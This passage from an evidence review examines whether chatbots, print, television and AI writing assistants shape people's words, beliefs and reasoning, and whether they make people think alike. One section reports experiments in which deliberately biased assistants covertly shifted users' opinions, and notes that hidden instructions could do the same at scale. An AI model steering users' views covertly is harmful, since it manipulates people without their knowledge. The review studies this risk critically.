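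The first two rows do not add up to 100% because participants sometimes used neither word or both. In the last row they had to pick one, so they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time and the other word 37%. The gap between the columns is 26 points in that row and about 35 in the row above. Many participants still preferred the chatbot's word when they could see both, so the chatbot had done more than bring that word to mind first.

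The effect appeared for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Only 15 participants (3%) reported noticing a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary when asked an open question. Some others probably noticed one but didn't think it worth mentioning. Even so, deliberate copying is unlikely to explain most of the result.

The experiment also makes it less likely that participants were only trying to help a machine understand them, because in the third stage they were speaking for another person. But they may have reused words that had just worked in the same kind of game. Yakura and colleagues say the effect generalizes to new contexts, which is too strong, since only the pictures and the audience changed. A better test would have had participants describe their own kitchen to a friend, with no sign that this was part of the same study.

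Participants had also practised saying the words. Someone who adopted "mug" early in the game could have said it aloud several times before the final test. Many chatbot users only read the replies or paste them into a document, so they may learn less from them.

### From minutes to years

The effect was still present after a three-minute delay, so it outlasts the conversation, but this doesn't show that it lasts until the next day. The gap fell from 44 to 35 points, but the pictures changed as well, so the fall doesn't measure how fast people forget. Yakura and colleagues describe their result as only an early signal of lasting change.

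After the experiment, the participants went back to families and colleagues who had their own word for a mug. A case from the 1990s suggests how much such surroundings can affect speech. Michele Sancier and Carol Fowler recorded a Brazilian student who travelled between Brazil and the United States. After a few months in either country, her "p" and "t" sounds had moved slightly toward the local ones in both her languages, and they moved back after her next trip. On this evidence, people can keep a change for as long as the exposure continues and lose it afterwards. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might therefore show a more lasting effect than someone who plays one short game.

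The choice of words also limits what we can predict from the experiment. Participants already knew both "mug" and "cup", and nobody would think less of them for using either, whereas "delve" was much rarer in speech and attracted ridicule. The experiment did not test whether people learn unfamiliar words from a chatbot, or whether they change their grammar or accent.

Earlier research on screens gives conflicting evidence about long-term effects. Gowenlock and colleagues reviewed 93 studies of children aged 3 to 11 and found that videos often taught specific words or structures in the short term. Over longer periods, viewing had either no link or a negative link with general language skills. Successful short experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects of years of viewing. The long-term results do not show that children forgot the words, since children who watch a lot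 may differ from others in family background and may spend less time talking and reading. Subtitling, by contrast, appears to have a very large positive effect over many years.

The difference may come from how much of the language people encounter elsewhere. For many Europeans, television was one of the few places to hear English outside school. A native English speaker who uses a chatbot also encounters English in hundreds of other sources, which should weaken the chatbot's influence. If so, chatbots may have their largest effect on people who use them in a language they rarely encounter elsewhere. Yakura and colleagues couldn't test this because they recruited native English speakers.

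### Comparing a chatbot with a person and a recording

Yakura and colleagues call their effect comparable in size to alignment between people. They did not run a group with a human partner, so that comparison relies on other experiments with different words and tasks. They also had no group that met the same words without a partner. The chatbot mainly described pictures in the game, so participants might have picked up "mug" just as readily from a printed list of descriptions.

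A direct test would randomly assign people to play the game with a chatbot, play it with a person who used the same words, or watch a replay of another participant's game. As in the Glasgow experiment, each viewer would be paired with a player, so that everyone met the same words equally often. Three simple explanations predict different results:

| What uptake depends on | Chatbot | Person | Replay |
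|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the words | High | High | High |
| A partner who replies | High | High | Low |
| A human partner who replies | Low | High | Low |

The researchers should also vary whether participants believe they are playing with a person or a chatbot. Half of each group could be misled about their partner. Branigan's results show that such beliefs can change alignment even when the partner's words stay the same.

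Such an experiment is feasible. Judging from the spread of Yakura and colleagues' results, a study of the same size, split into three equal groups, could estimate the difference between any two groups to within about six percentage points. Researchers should test participants again after a week and after several months, in conversation not obviously connected with the game. Some participants should also play repeatedly, because regular users encounter the words a chatbot favours many times.

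A spoken version of the experiment would test the sceptics' main claim more directly. The chatbot, the person and the replay could all use the same unfamiliar accent, and the researchers could measure whether participants' own vowels shifted toward it and whether the shift lasted.

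## Natural experiments and surveys on whether print and broadcasting changed thinking

Experiments show what people pick up from a screen in minutes or days, but people usually worry about the effects of watching television for years. Researchers cannot assign children to grow up with or without a television, so economists look for natural experiments, in which an event outside their control gives some people access to a medium before others. Surveys of viewers cover more countries and topics, but they are weaker evidence of causation.

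The fear combines three claims: that a medium changes what people believe, how well they reason, and how alike they are. If a soap opera persuades viewers that small families are best, their beliefs have changed, but they may reason as well as before. They may not have become more alike either, because if the programme persuades only viewers who were already leaning that way, the audience ends up more divided.

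### Literacy and reasoning

Some scholars have claimed that writing transformed how people reason. In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that the spread of the alphabet in ancient Greece laid the basis for new logical operations. Walter Ong, a historian of ideas, argued that the printing press produced a new form of intellectual inquiry. In *Unpackaging literacy* (1978), the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole object that these arguments draw conclusions about individual minds from the history of cultures. Even if people needed writing to invent a way of reasoning, someone today might learn it by listening to a teacher.

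In Senegal, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to sort pictures or objects into groups. Children who attended school switched more readily between sorting by colour, shape and use than those who did not, and found it easier to explain their choices. Greenfield linked this to written language. But the schoolchildren had also spent years answering teachers' questions, so schooling itself, rather than literacy, could have made the difference.

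Scribner and Cole were able to separate literacy from schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, and between 20% and 25% of the men could read and write it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes tests of more than 700 adults, followed by smaller studies based on what the Vai used writing for.

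| Test | How people literate in the Vai script compared with others |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects and verbal reasoning | No better than people who could not read; years of schooling did improve performance |
| Talking about language, such as saying what is wrong with a sentence | Slightly better on some tasks, with no general advantage |
| Explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it | Much better, both face to face and in a dictated letter |
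| Repeating and understanding sentences heard word by word | No better |
| Repeating and understanding sentences heard syllable by syllable | Advanced readers did better than everyone else |

The skills that improved were ones the Vai practised when reading and writing. A good Vai letter begins by telling the reader what it is about, and literate men often explained the game the same way, starting with a general description of a race between two players. The script doesn't mark tones or the spaces between words, so readers say strings of syllables aloud until they recognize words, which is close to what the syllable test required.

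The study is strong evidence that learning to read and write does not by itself improve general reasoning. The men were not randomly assigned to learn the script, but if abler men had been more likely to learn it, those who learned it should have done better on the general tests, and they did not.

Scribner and Cole's study of the Vai is much weaker evidence about print, because the Vai wrote mainly letters, business records and lists of funeral gifts, and reading was not prominent in their villages. Someone who spends years reading and criticizing printed arguments might gain more. Scribner and Cole expected this, since they thought skills would become more general as people used writing for more purposes.

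Later research has found wider effects. In *The literate mind*, Eviatar and Huettig (2021) list studies linking literacy to better verbal memory, faster visual search and higher scores on Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. Raven's test has little to do with reading, so a gain there would be hard to explain as the result of reading practice. However, in studies that compare literate with illiterate adults, differences in schooling and wealth may again account for part of the result. *The Enhanced Literate Mind Hypothesis* attributes gains to extensive exposure to written language as well as to knowing how to read. That is compatible with the Vai results, because the Vai had little to read.

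### Television and test scores

American television reached some cities several years before others, which created a natural experiment. Stations began to spread after the Second World War, but expansion stopped from 1948 to 1952 for regulatory reasons (Maclean's, *Go ahead, watch some TV*). In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) used these delays to estimate television's effect on children. The test scores came from a 1965 survey by the sociologist James Coleman, which covered more than 300,000 students aged 11, 14 and 17, according to Tonn's *Television and Achievement* (2006).

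Cities that got television early may have been richer than those that got it late, so it helps to compare students of different ages within each city. A 17-year-old in the survey was born in about 1948 and an 11-year-old in about 1954. Where television arrived in 1954, the older student had spent nearly all the preschool years without it, while the younger had it from birth. Where it arrived in 1948, both had it from birth. If preschool television was harmful, younger students should have done worse relative to older ones in the late city than in the early city. Lasting differences between the cities, such as wealth, cancel out because they affect both ages. The method still assumes that late cities weren't changing in some other way that affected younger children.

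Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign of harm. Their best estimate is that each extra year of preschool television raised average scores by 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. They could rule out a fall of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The gains in reading and general knowledge were only marginally significant, and were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and nonwhite children. Television may have exposed some of these children to more English and more information than they would otherwise have encountered.

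A programme designed to teach had clearer benefits. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found that children with better access to *Sesame Street* in its early days did better once they started school (*New study finds "Sesame Street" improves school readiness*, 2015).

Entertainment television in Italy seems to have had the opposite effect. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, reached some parts of the country earlier than others in the 1980s. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people who received it early were more likely to support his party at its first election, in 1994, and that the difference persisted for five elections. Mediaset broadcast only entertainment in those early years, so slanted news could not have caused the difference. The effect came mainly from the very young and the elderly, who watched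 the most. People exposed to Mediaset early as children were also less "cognitively sophisticated" and less civic-minded as adults.

The American and Italian results can both be right, because the effect of television depends on what it replaces. An American child of 1950 might have gone from no television to some. Italian families already had RAI, the state broadcaster, and Mediaset added lighter programmes and more hours of viewing. The studies also measured different things, since the Americans took school tests as adolescents and the Italians were adults.

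Weaker reasoning is a less certain explanation for the Italian votes. Angelucci and De Sio (2023) argue in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* that the programmes left a cultural legacy by presenting some values and worldviews more than others. On that account, viewers came to want different things, which Berlusconi offered. Early access could have affected both values and reasoning, and the timing of Mediaset's arrival cannot show which changed the votes.

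### Cable television in Indian villages

Print also changed beliefs, at least in religion. The economist Jared Rubin found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Presses tended to open in cities that already differed from others, so he used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, to estimate how much of the difference was due to printing. Researchers have studied television's effect on beliefs more directly, by asking the same people questions before and after it arrived.

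The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied the arrival of cable television in Indian villages, using a survey of 2,700 households in 180 villages, repeated over three years from 2001. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages during the survey, while 91 had it throughout and 68 never got it. Jensen and Oster compared changes in women's answers in the 21 villages with changes in the other villages over the same period.

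A 2009 study concluded that cable television made women less accepting of wife-beating, less likely to prefer sons, and more independent, for example in spending money and visiting friends. Fertility fell, and more young girls went to school. These changes appeared in the year cable arrived. Oxfam's *How Soap Operas and cable TV promote women's rights and family planning* quotes a summary of the research that compares some of the effects to those of about five years of education.

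Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones re-analysed the data in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (2014) and then in a shorter article, *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018). They could reproduce most of the original results but doubted several conclusions.

One dispute is about how to measure acceptance of wife-beating. The survey asked each woman whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. After cable arrived, women accepted an average of 0.16 fewer situations, equivalent to about one woman in six accepting one fewer. Jensen and Oster had described one question as asking about a wife whose family failed to provide money or jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without this question, the fall is 0.11 and only marginally significant.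 Cable also had no measurable effect on the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations.

Jensen and Oster replied to the 2014 version that they had tried 18 ways of combining the answers, and 17 gave statistically significant results. The economist Berk Özler, who quotes their reply in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, agreed with them. He thought it arbitrary to drop the question with one of the strongest effects, and complained that the re-analysis ran 54 subgroup tests without allowing for the chance results that so many tests produce. Staff of 3ie, which funded the re-analysis, wrote on a World Bank blog that they did not think it proved or disproved the original study.

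The reply is convincing about the average of the six answers. The misdescribed question still asked about wife-beating, so there is no strong reason to leave it out. But none of the 18 versions uses the stricter test of whether a woman rejects beating altogether. Women may have accepted beating in slightly fewer situations without any change in the share who rejected it outright.

More importantly, cable had almost no effect on women with no schooling, who made up 53.8% of the sample. The number of situations fell by about 0.06 among them, compared with 0.32 among women with some education. Özler distrusted subgroup results like this one, but Jensen and Oster had themselves reported larger effects for more educated women.

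Only 21 villages in the study changed their access to cable, and a study that small can easily produce a significant result by chance. Women in homes without a television also became more independent. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or talked to people who did, but something else that arrived with cable could have affected everyone. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that attitudes can change quickly, though it is a poor guide to how much they changed.

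### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of Globo, Brazil's main producer of telenovelas. The network reached different areas in different years, so they could compare birth rates before and after its signal arrived with rates in areas that did not have it yet. Globo's programmes portrayed families far smaller than most viewers' own. Legally Sociable's *Evidence* (2012), a summary of the research, reports that nearly three-quarters of the main female characters of childbearing age had no children and a fifth had one. Writers kept families small partly so that viewers had fewer characters to follow.

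Women in areas with Globo's signal had about 5% fewer births, similar to the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years, which suggests many were deciding to stop having children. Brazil's fertility rate more than halved between 1960 and 2000, so Globo can explain only a small part of the decline.

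Baby names help show that viewers were responding to the soap operas. The 20 most popular names for newborns included that of a main character from a current telenovela in about a third of areas that received Globo, compared with 8.5% of areas that didn't. Better roads or new clinics could also have lowered fertility, but they would not lead parents to name a baby after a character. The names don't prove that the plots also changed family size.

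Lieberson's research on names is a reason for some caution, since he found that celebrities' names were usually already becoming more popular. But the Brazilian study compares places with and without the signal in the same year, so a national fashion for a name should appear in both.

### Do heavy viewers come to think alike?

All these studies estimate whether a group changed on average. Cultivation theory, developed by the communication researcher George Gerbner from the late 1960s, also makes a claim about how alike people become. Gerbner thought that television's effect came from its whole output, which repeats the same picture of society across news, drama and comedy, and that people who watch a lot gradually come to accept that picture. To test this, he compared how many heavy and light viewers gave the "television answer" to a question. For example, according to *A First Look*, heavy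 viewers thought that 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1% did.

Simply Psychology's *Cultivation Theory In Media* defines "mainstreaming", a part of cultivation theory, as the process by which viewers from diverse backgrounds come to share one outlook. In a hypothetical survey, 70% of conservatives and 30% of liberals support a policy among light viewers, a gap of 40 points. Among heavy viewers, 65% of conservatives and 55% of liberals support it, a gap of 10 points. Gerbner and his colleagues reported patterns of this kind in American surveys in the early 1980s. On several questions, including some about race, heavy-viewing liberals gave answers much closer to those of conservatives than light-viewing liberals did.

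These surveys compared different people at one time, so they do not show that anyone's views changed. Heavy viewers also tended to have less education, and people with less education may attach less meaning to the labels "liberal" and "conservative". If so, heavy viewers who called themselves liberal and those who called themselves conservative would have held similar opinions even without television.

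The sociologist Paul Hirsch re-analysed the same national survey in 1980 and 1981 and rejected most of Gerbner's conclusions. He separated non-viewers from light viewers, and people who watched eight or more hours a day from other heavy viewers. Non-viewers were often more fearful than light viewers, and the most extreme viewers were sometimes less fearful than other heavy viewers. If television made people fearful, fear should have increased with viewing. When Hirsch controlled for several background factors at once, such as age, education and race, little of the link with viewing remained.

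Hirsch also objected that Gerbner had made the theory impossible to refute. Gerbner had proposed both mainstreaming and "resonance", in which television has a stronger effect on people whose lives resemble what they see. A drama about urban crime might frighten city residents most, widening the gap between them and everyone else. Gerbner could therefore attribute convergence between groups to mainstreaming and divergence to resonance. His team could have met this objection by stating in advance which questions and groups should show each pattern.

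Decades of further research have found a weak link between television viewing and beliefs. Across 406 independent samples since the 1970s, the average correlation is 0.107, so viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in beliefs. If half of a population watched a lot and half held a certain belief, about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers would hold it. The link has stayed fairly stable even as television grew from a few channels to hundreds. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found a similar average correlation of 0.123 for social media across 66 samples.

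One badly analysed survey could not have produced all of these correlations, so their stability rebuts part of Hirsch's criticism. The correlations don't show which way the cause runs, because frightened people may stay at home and watch more television. They don't support mainstreaming either, because a correlation of 0.107 describes an average difference between heavy and light viewers, and would be the same whether or not heavy viewers resembled one another.

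### Which claim has the most support?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that media change beliefs and norms. The Brazilian study is the most persuasive because it combines a gradual rollout with independent evidence from baby names. The effects are usually small, such as a 5% fall in births. The fastest reported change, in the Indian villages, took less than a year, while the Italian voting difference was still present decades after Mediaset arrived.

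There is less evidence that print and broadcasting changed how people reason, and the effect depends on what people read or watch. Among the Vai, learning to read and write outside school improved particular skills. Early American television did no detectable harm to reasoning, but Italian entertainment television probably did some harm.

The claim that people became more alike has the least support. None of the rollout studies measured how widely people's beliefs or abilities varied before and after television arrived. The closest evidence comes from comparing how much different groups changed, since a medium narrows the gap between two groups when it has more effect on the one that was behind.

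| Rollout | Average change | Who changed most | Likely effect on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| American television | Test scores up 0.02 standard deviations per preschool year | Children of less educated mothers, among others | Narrower |
| Globo in Brazil | About 5% fewer births | Poorer women, who had more children on average | Narrower |
| Cable in India | 0.16 fewer situations in which women accepted beating | Women with some education | Wider |
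| Mediaset in Italy | More votes for Berlusconi's party | The very young and the elderly | Unclear |

The Indian result shows why a change in the average is a poor guide to whether people have become more alike. Cable changed the attitudes of women with more education, who were already more independent, and left other women's almost unchanged, so it probably increased the differences within a village. Print may also have increased differences, on a much larger scale, by helping Protestant ideas spread through Europe, which had mostly shared one church.

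## Experiments on whether AI assistance narrows ideas, opinions and reasoning

Experiments with AI assistants can test directly whether people come to think more alike, which the television rollout studies could not. Researchers can give an assistant to some people at random and compare how much each group's work varies. Several experiments found that people's ideas became more alike when the AI supplied them, though a large experiment in 2026 did not find this. Almost no studies have tested whether people who use AI also come to reason alike.

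### Do different models give the same answers?

An assistant can make its users' ideas more alike only if it gives many of them similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers per model to each request and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with scores close to 1 for texts with similar content. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

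A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but much less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues accept in the current version of their paper that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

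The original study also did not ask people the same questions. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted identical one-word answers instead of using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree request. One answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 categories, and when Parikh asked the models to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Psychologists had already recorded which examples people name in 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of those. This is good evidence that models vary less than people, although tasks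 like naming a tree require little imagination.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) investigated where the similarity comes from. A company first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further on examples of instructions and good answers. Fortier and colleagues trained a base model on about 1,000 such examples. Thirty were metaphors, but none concerned the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still favoured one particular comparison for each of four topics, such as a river for time.

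They then added one metaphor for each topic. When it was the one the model already used most, its share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. The model did not adopt far-fetched metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, when they were added once. The one for time took hold only after five to seven repetitions. This suggests that later training mostly strengthens tendencies the base model already has.

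If so, people who use different assistants may still get much the same ideas, because companies train their base models on similar text. Juzek found that GPT and Gemini overuse partly different words, but two models can word the same idea differently. Changing the request may help more than switching assistants. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

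### Stories and essays

The best-known experiment on people is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

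Stories by people who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which roughly meant how publishable they seemed. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained most, and the best writers gained almost nothing. But the stories became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with five. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, so the effect is small and a reader might not notice it in a handful of stories.

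Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which every writer gains from using AI but their writing as a whole becomes narrower. The comparison depends on how many writers use similar models. A novelist who takes an idea from ChatGPT may add something new to a bookshop, but may not if 1,000 others do the same.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether an assistant can reduce differences between cultures. They randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write about their own culture with or without AI suggestions that appeared as they typed. With suggestions, the Indian participants' essays became more like the Americans'. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), the Indian participants' descriptions of their festivals and foods became more generic or exoticized.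 The Americans also gained more productivity, and the Indians needed more effort to get a similar benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues call this concrete evidence of "AI colonialism". The experiment shows that suggestions can move people toward another culture's way of writing, and the random assignment makes the suggestions the likely cause. But each of the four groups had only about 30 people, and the experiment doesn't show that the Indian participants wrote differently afterwards.

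### Supplying ideas or polishing them

How much AI assistance narrows people's ideas seems to depend a lot on how they use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors and explain them. Some wrote without AI, some received both the metaphor and the explanation from it, and others had to think of their own metaphor before the AI helped them explain it. The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were to the group's average, so a higher number means less variety.

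| How people worked | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain the person's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but their variety hardly changed when people thought of their own. Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. This difference almost disappeared when the AI supplied the ideas, but that change was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

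When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the responses from both groups with AI were more uniform than those from the group without it. Polishing preserved people's ideas but made their wording more alike, much as a printing house could make spelling uniform without changing an author's argument.

This experiment also provides the human comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate the participants, using details such as each person's age, education and first language. Every set of imitated metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the metaphors that people wrote with AI suggestions. Making the models' choices more random increased variety, but the only configuration that approached human variety did so partly by producing gibberish.

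People may still prefer AI assistance even though it reduces variety. A panel of 351 raters gave higher marks to metaphors written with AI ideas. A student who wants a good grade therefore has a reason to accept the AI's idea, even if the class ends up with fewer distinct ideas.

### An experiment that found no narrowing

Not every writing experiment has found a loss of variety. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, 398 people read the same four summaries of evidence and wrote essays about the four-day working week. The spread of essays around their group's average was 0.179 among the 99 people who wrote alone and 0.188 among the 98 who could use an ordinary chatbot throughout. One hundred essays written by AI alone had a spread of 0.065.

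The chatbot still strongly influenced the essays. On average, 47% of the text in the chatbot group's essays matched its replies word for word. On the main dimension along which the essays differed, the group's average was about a quarter of the way from the unaided essays to the AI's. If some participants relied heavily on the chatbot and others barely used it, their essays could move toward the AI's on average and remain just as varied, much as the office's wording becomes less uniform when two of the four colleagues switch to "delve into". Variety might fall if nearly everyone came to rely on the chatbot.

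The reading material may also have hidden a narrowing effect. People working from the same four summaries already have much in common, so the AI had fewer differences to remove than it would in stories on any subject. The researchers did not formally test whether the groups were equally varied, so a modest narrowing remains possible.

Two other experiments, both cited by Su and colleagues, also had conflicting results. In one, by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people who wrote arguments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced essays that were more alike and made fewer distinct points. In the other, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, seeing many AI-generated examples made a group's ideas more varied. This may be because a set of examples can suggest several directions, whereas an assistant that completes a sentence usually suggests one.

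In recent experiments, people in the unaided group may also secretly use AI, which would understate the difference between the groups. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, excluded seven of their 54 participants for using outside tools, and cite an estimate that 33–46% of online workers use language models for writing tasks. Su and colleagues blocked pasting from other programs, but participants could still have typed out text from another screen.

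### Writing with a biased assistant

An assistant may influence people's opinions as well as their ideas. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people without one. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

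The newest follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes shifted by an average of about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

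Participants generally did not notice the influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the assistant's bias to them, before or after the writing task, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people who write an opinion in their own essay come to regard it as theirs, but this cannot be the whole explanation if people also shifted without accepting the suggested text.

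*Reactive Writers* (Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found that writers often judged and developed the assistant's ideas before they had fully formed their own. A suggestion can influence an essay even if the writer deletes it, because it has already determined what the writer is thinking about.

As with television, the average opinion can shift without people's opinions becoming more alike. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and the assistant is biased towards 5. If each person moves up by half a point, they are as far apart as before. If each moves a quarter of the way to 5, they end up at 2.75, 3.5 and 4.25, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. Assistants with opposite biases could push their users further apart. The published averages do not show which of these happened.

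### Choosing a model's defaults on purpose

The researchers in these experiments deliberately biased their assistants. A company or government could do the same by adding a hidden instruction to every conversation or by training the model to favour one side. The experiments suggest that many users would not notice. Since explaining the bias did not help, a label such as "this assistant may be biased" would probably offer little protection.

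Governments have tried to influence opinion through broadcasting for a century, but opponents could listen to the same programme and answer it. An assistant's suggestions are harder to answer because they appear in millions of private drafts. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major providers know little about how companies choose their assistants' settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are. It also warns that one change could affect groups differently. For example, an assistant made more soothing in political conversations might play down one community's anger about policing but leave another's complaints about tax unchanged.

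AI models can also influence users by leaving things out. Sourati and colleagues mention that the Chinese model Qwen refuses to answer some politically sensitive questions, which limits what users can learn from it. The writing experiments tested biased suggestions, so they cannot show how much a refusal changes anyone's opinion.

The effect on a whole country is uncertain. Participants reported their attitudes soon after writing about one issue, whereas voters also hear from friends, parties and the news. If a third of voters wrote about a policy with a biased assistant and each voter's attitude moved half a point, the national average would move by about 0.17 points, provided the effect lasted until they voted. That could decide a close referendum, but few people write about any one policy, and the effect might fade within days.

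Bhat and colleagues note that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer, so companies cannot avoid the problem by declaring their assistants neutral. But companies could set defaults that protect variety, such as having the assistant offer several different ideas or ask for the user's own idea before suggesting any.

### After the assistant is gone

The most direct test of whether people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI is *When ChatGPT is Gone*, a 2024 study of 61 college students by Qinghan Liu and colleagues. Some of the students used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. When they worked without it on the seventh day and again after a month, their performance had returned to its original level, but their ideas were still more alike than those of students who had never used it. This is evidence of a lasting effect, but from a very small group.

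In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased toward "sad". They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Over the session, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also became more biased. This means they had learned the bias rather than just deferring to the AI, though the experiment does not show how long the learned bias would last.

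In a study of brain activity by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. The study is often cited as evidence of lasting harm, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the later session, in which the groups swapped and people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Weaker connections might mean that the task had become easier, and they do not show whether people's ideas had become more alike.

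### Does it help to think first?

According to Su and colleagues, Qin and colleagues found in 2025 that writers who formed their own ideas before consulting an AI had more original ideas, and more confidence in their creativity, than writers who had AI from the start. Dong and Yakura's results support this, since metaphors stayed varied when people had to invent their own first.

Su and colleagues tested a chatbot that would discuss the essay from the start but not write any of it until the user had stated a position and a reason for it. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, this reduced the share of copied text from 47% to 27% and kept the essays closer to those written without help. It did not make the essays more varied, but the ordinary chatbot had not reduced their variety.

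A second group had to wait for the writing feature regardless of what they had written. These participants copied about as little, at 25%, even though most of those who got the feature had not yet written both a position and a reason. The delay alone may explain the fall in copying. The comparison is imperfect because 34 of the 94 people in this group submitted their essays without getting the feature, some because of a software fault.

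Thinking before using AI can also be a disadvantage when time is short. In a 2026 experiment by Zhi and colleagues (also summarized by Su and colleagues), early access to AI helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could harm it when they had enough. Starting alone may therefore help a student who has a week to write an essay, but it may not help someone who has ten minutes to answer an email.

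### Similar answers and similar reasoning

Sourati and colleagues make the fullest case that AI could narrow reasoning itself in their opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. The final version appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. They argue that models favour common patterns in their training text, which over-represents wealthy Western societies, and that hundreds of millions of people now rely on a few models. Users may come to see a model's way of reasoning as the correct one, and future models will learn from what those users write.

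They accept that books and schools also spread standard ways of thinking. But a pupil who learns a method at school still has to apply it, and may adapt it. An assistant can carry out the reasoning and put it into words, so its user may never practise the method. The Vai study gives this some indirect support, since its participants improved mainly at the skills they used. It suggests that people who let an assistant write their arguments could get less practice at building arguments and more at judging them.

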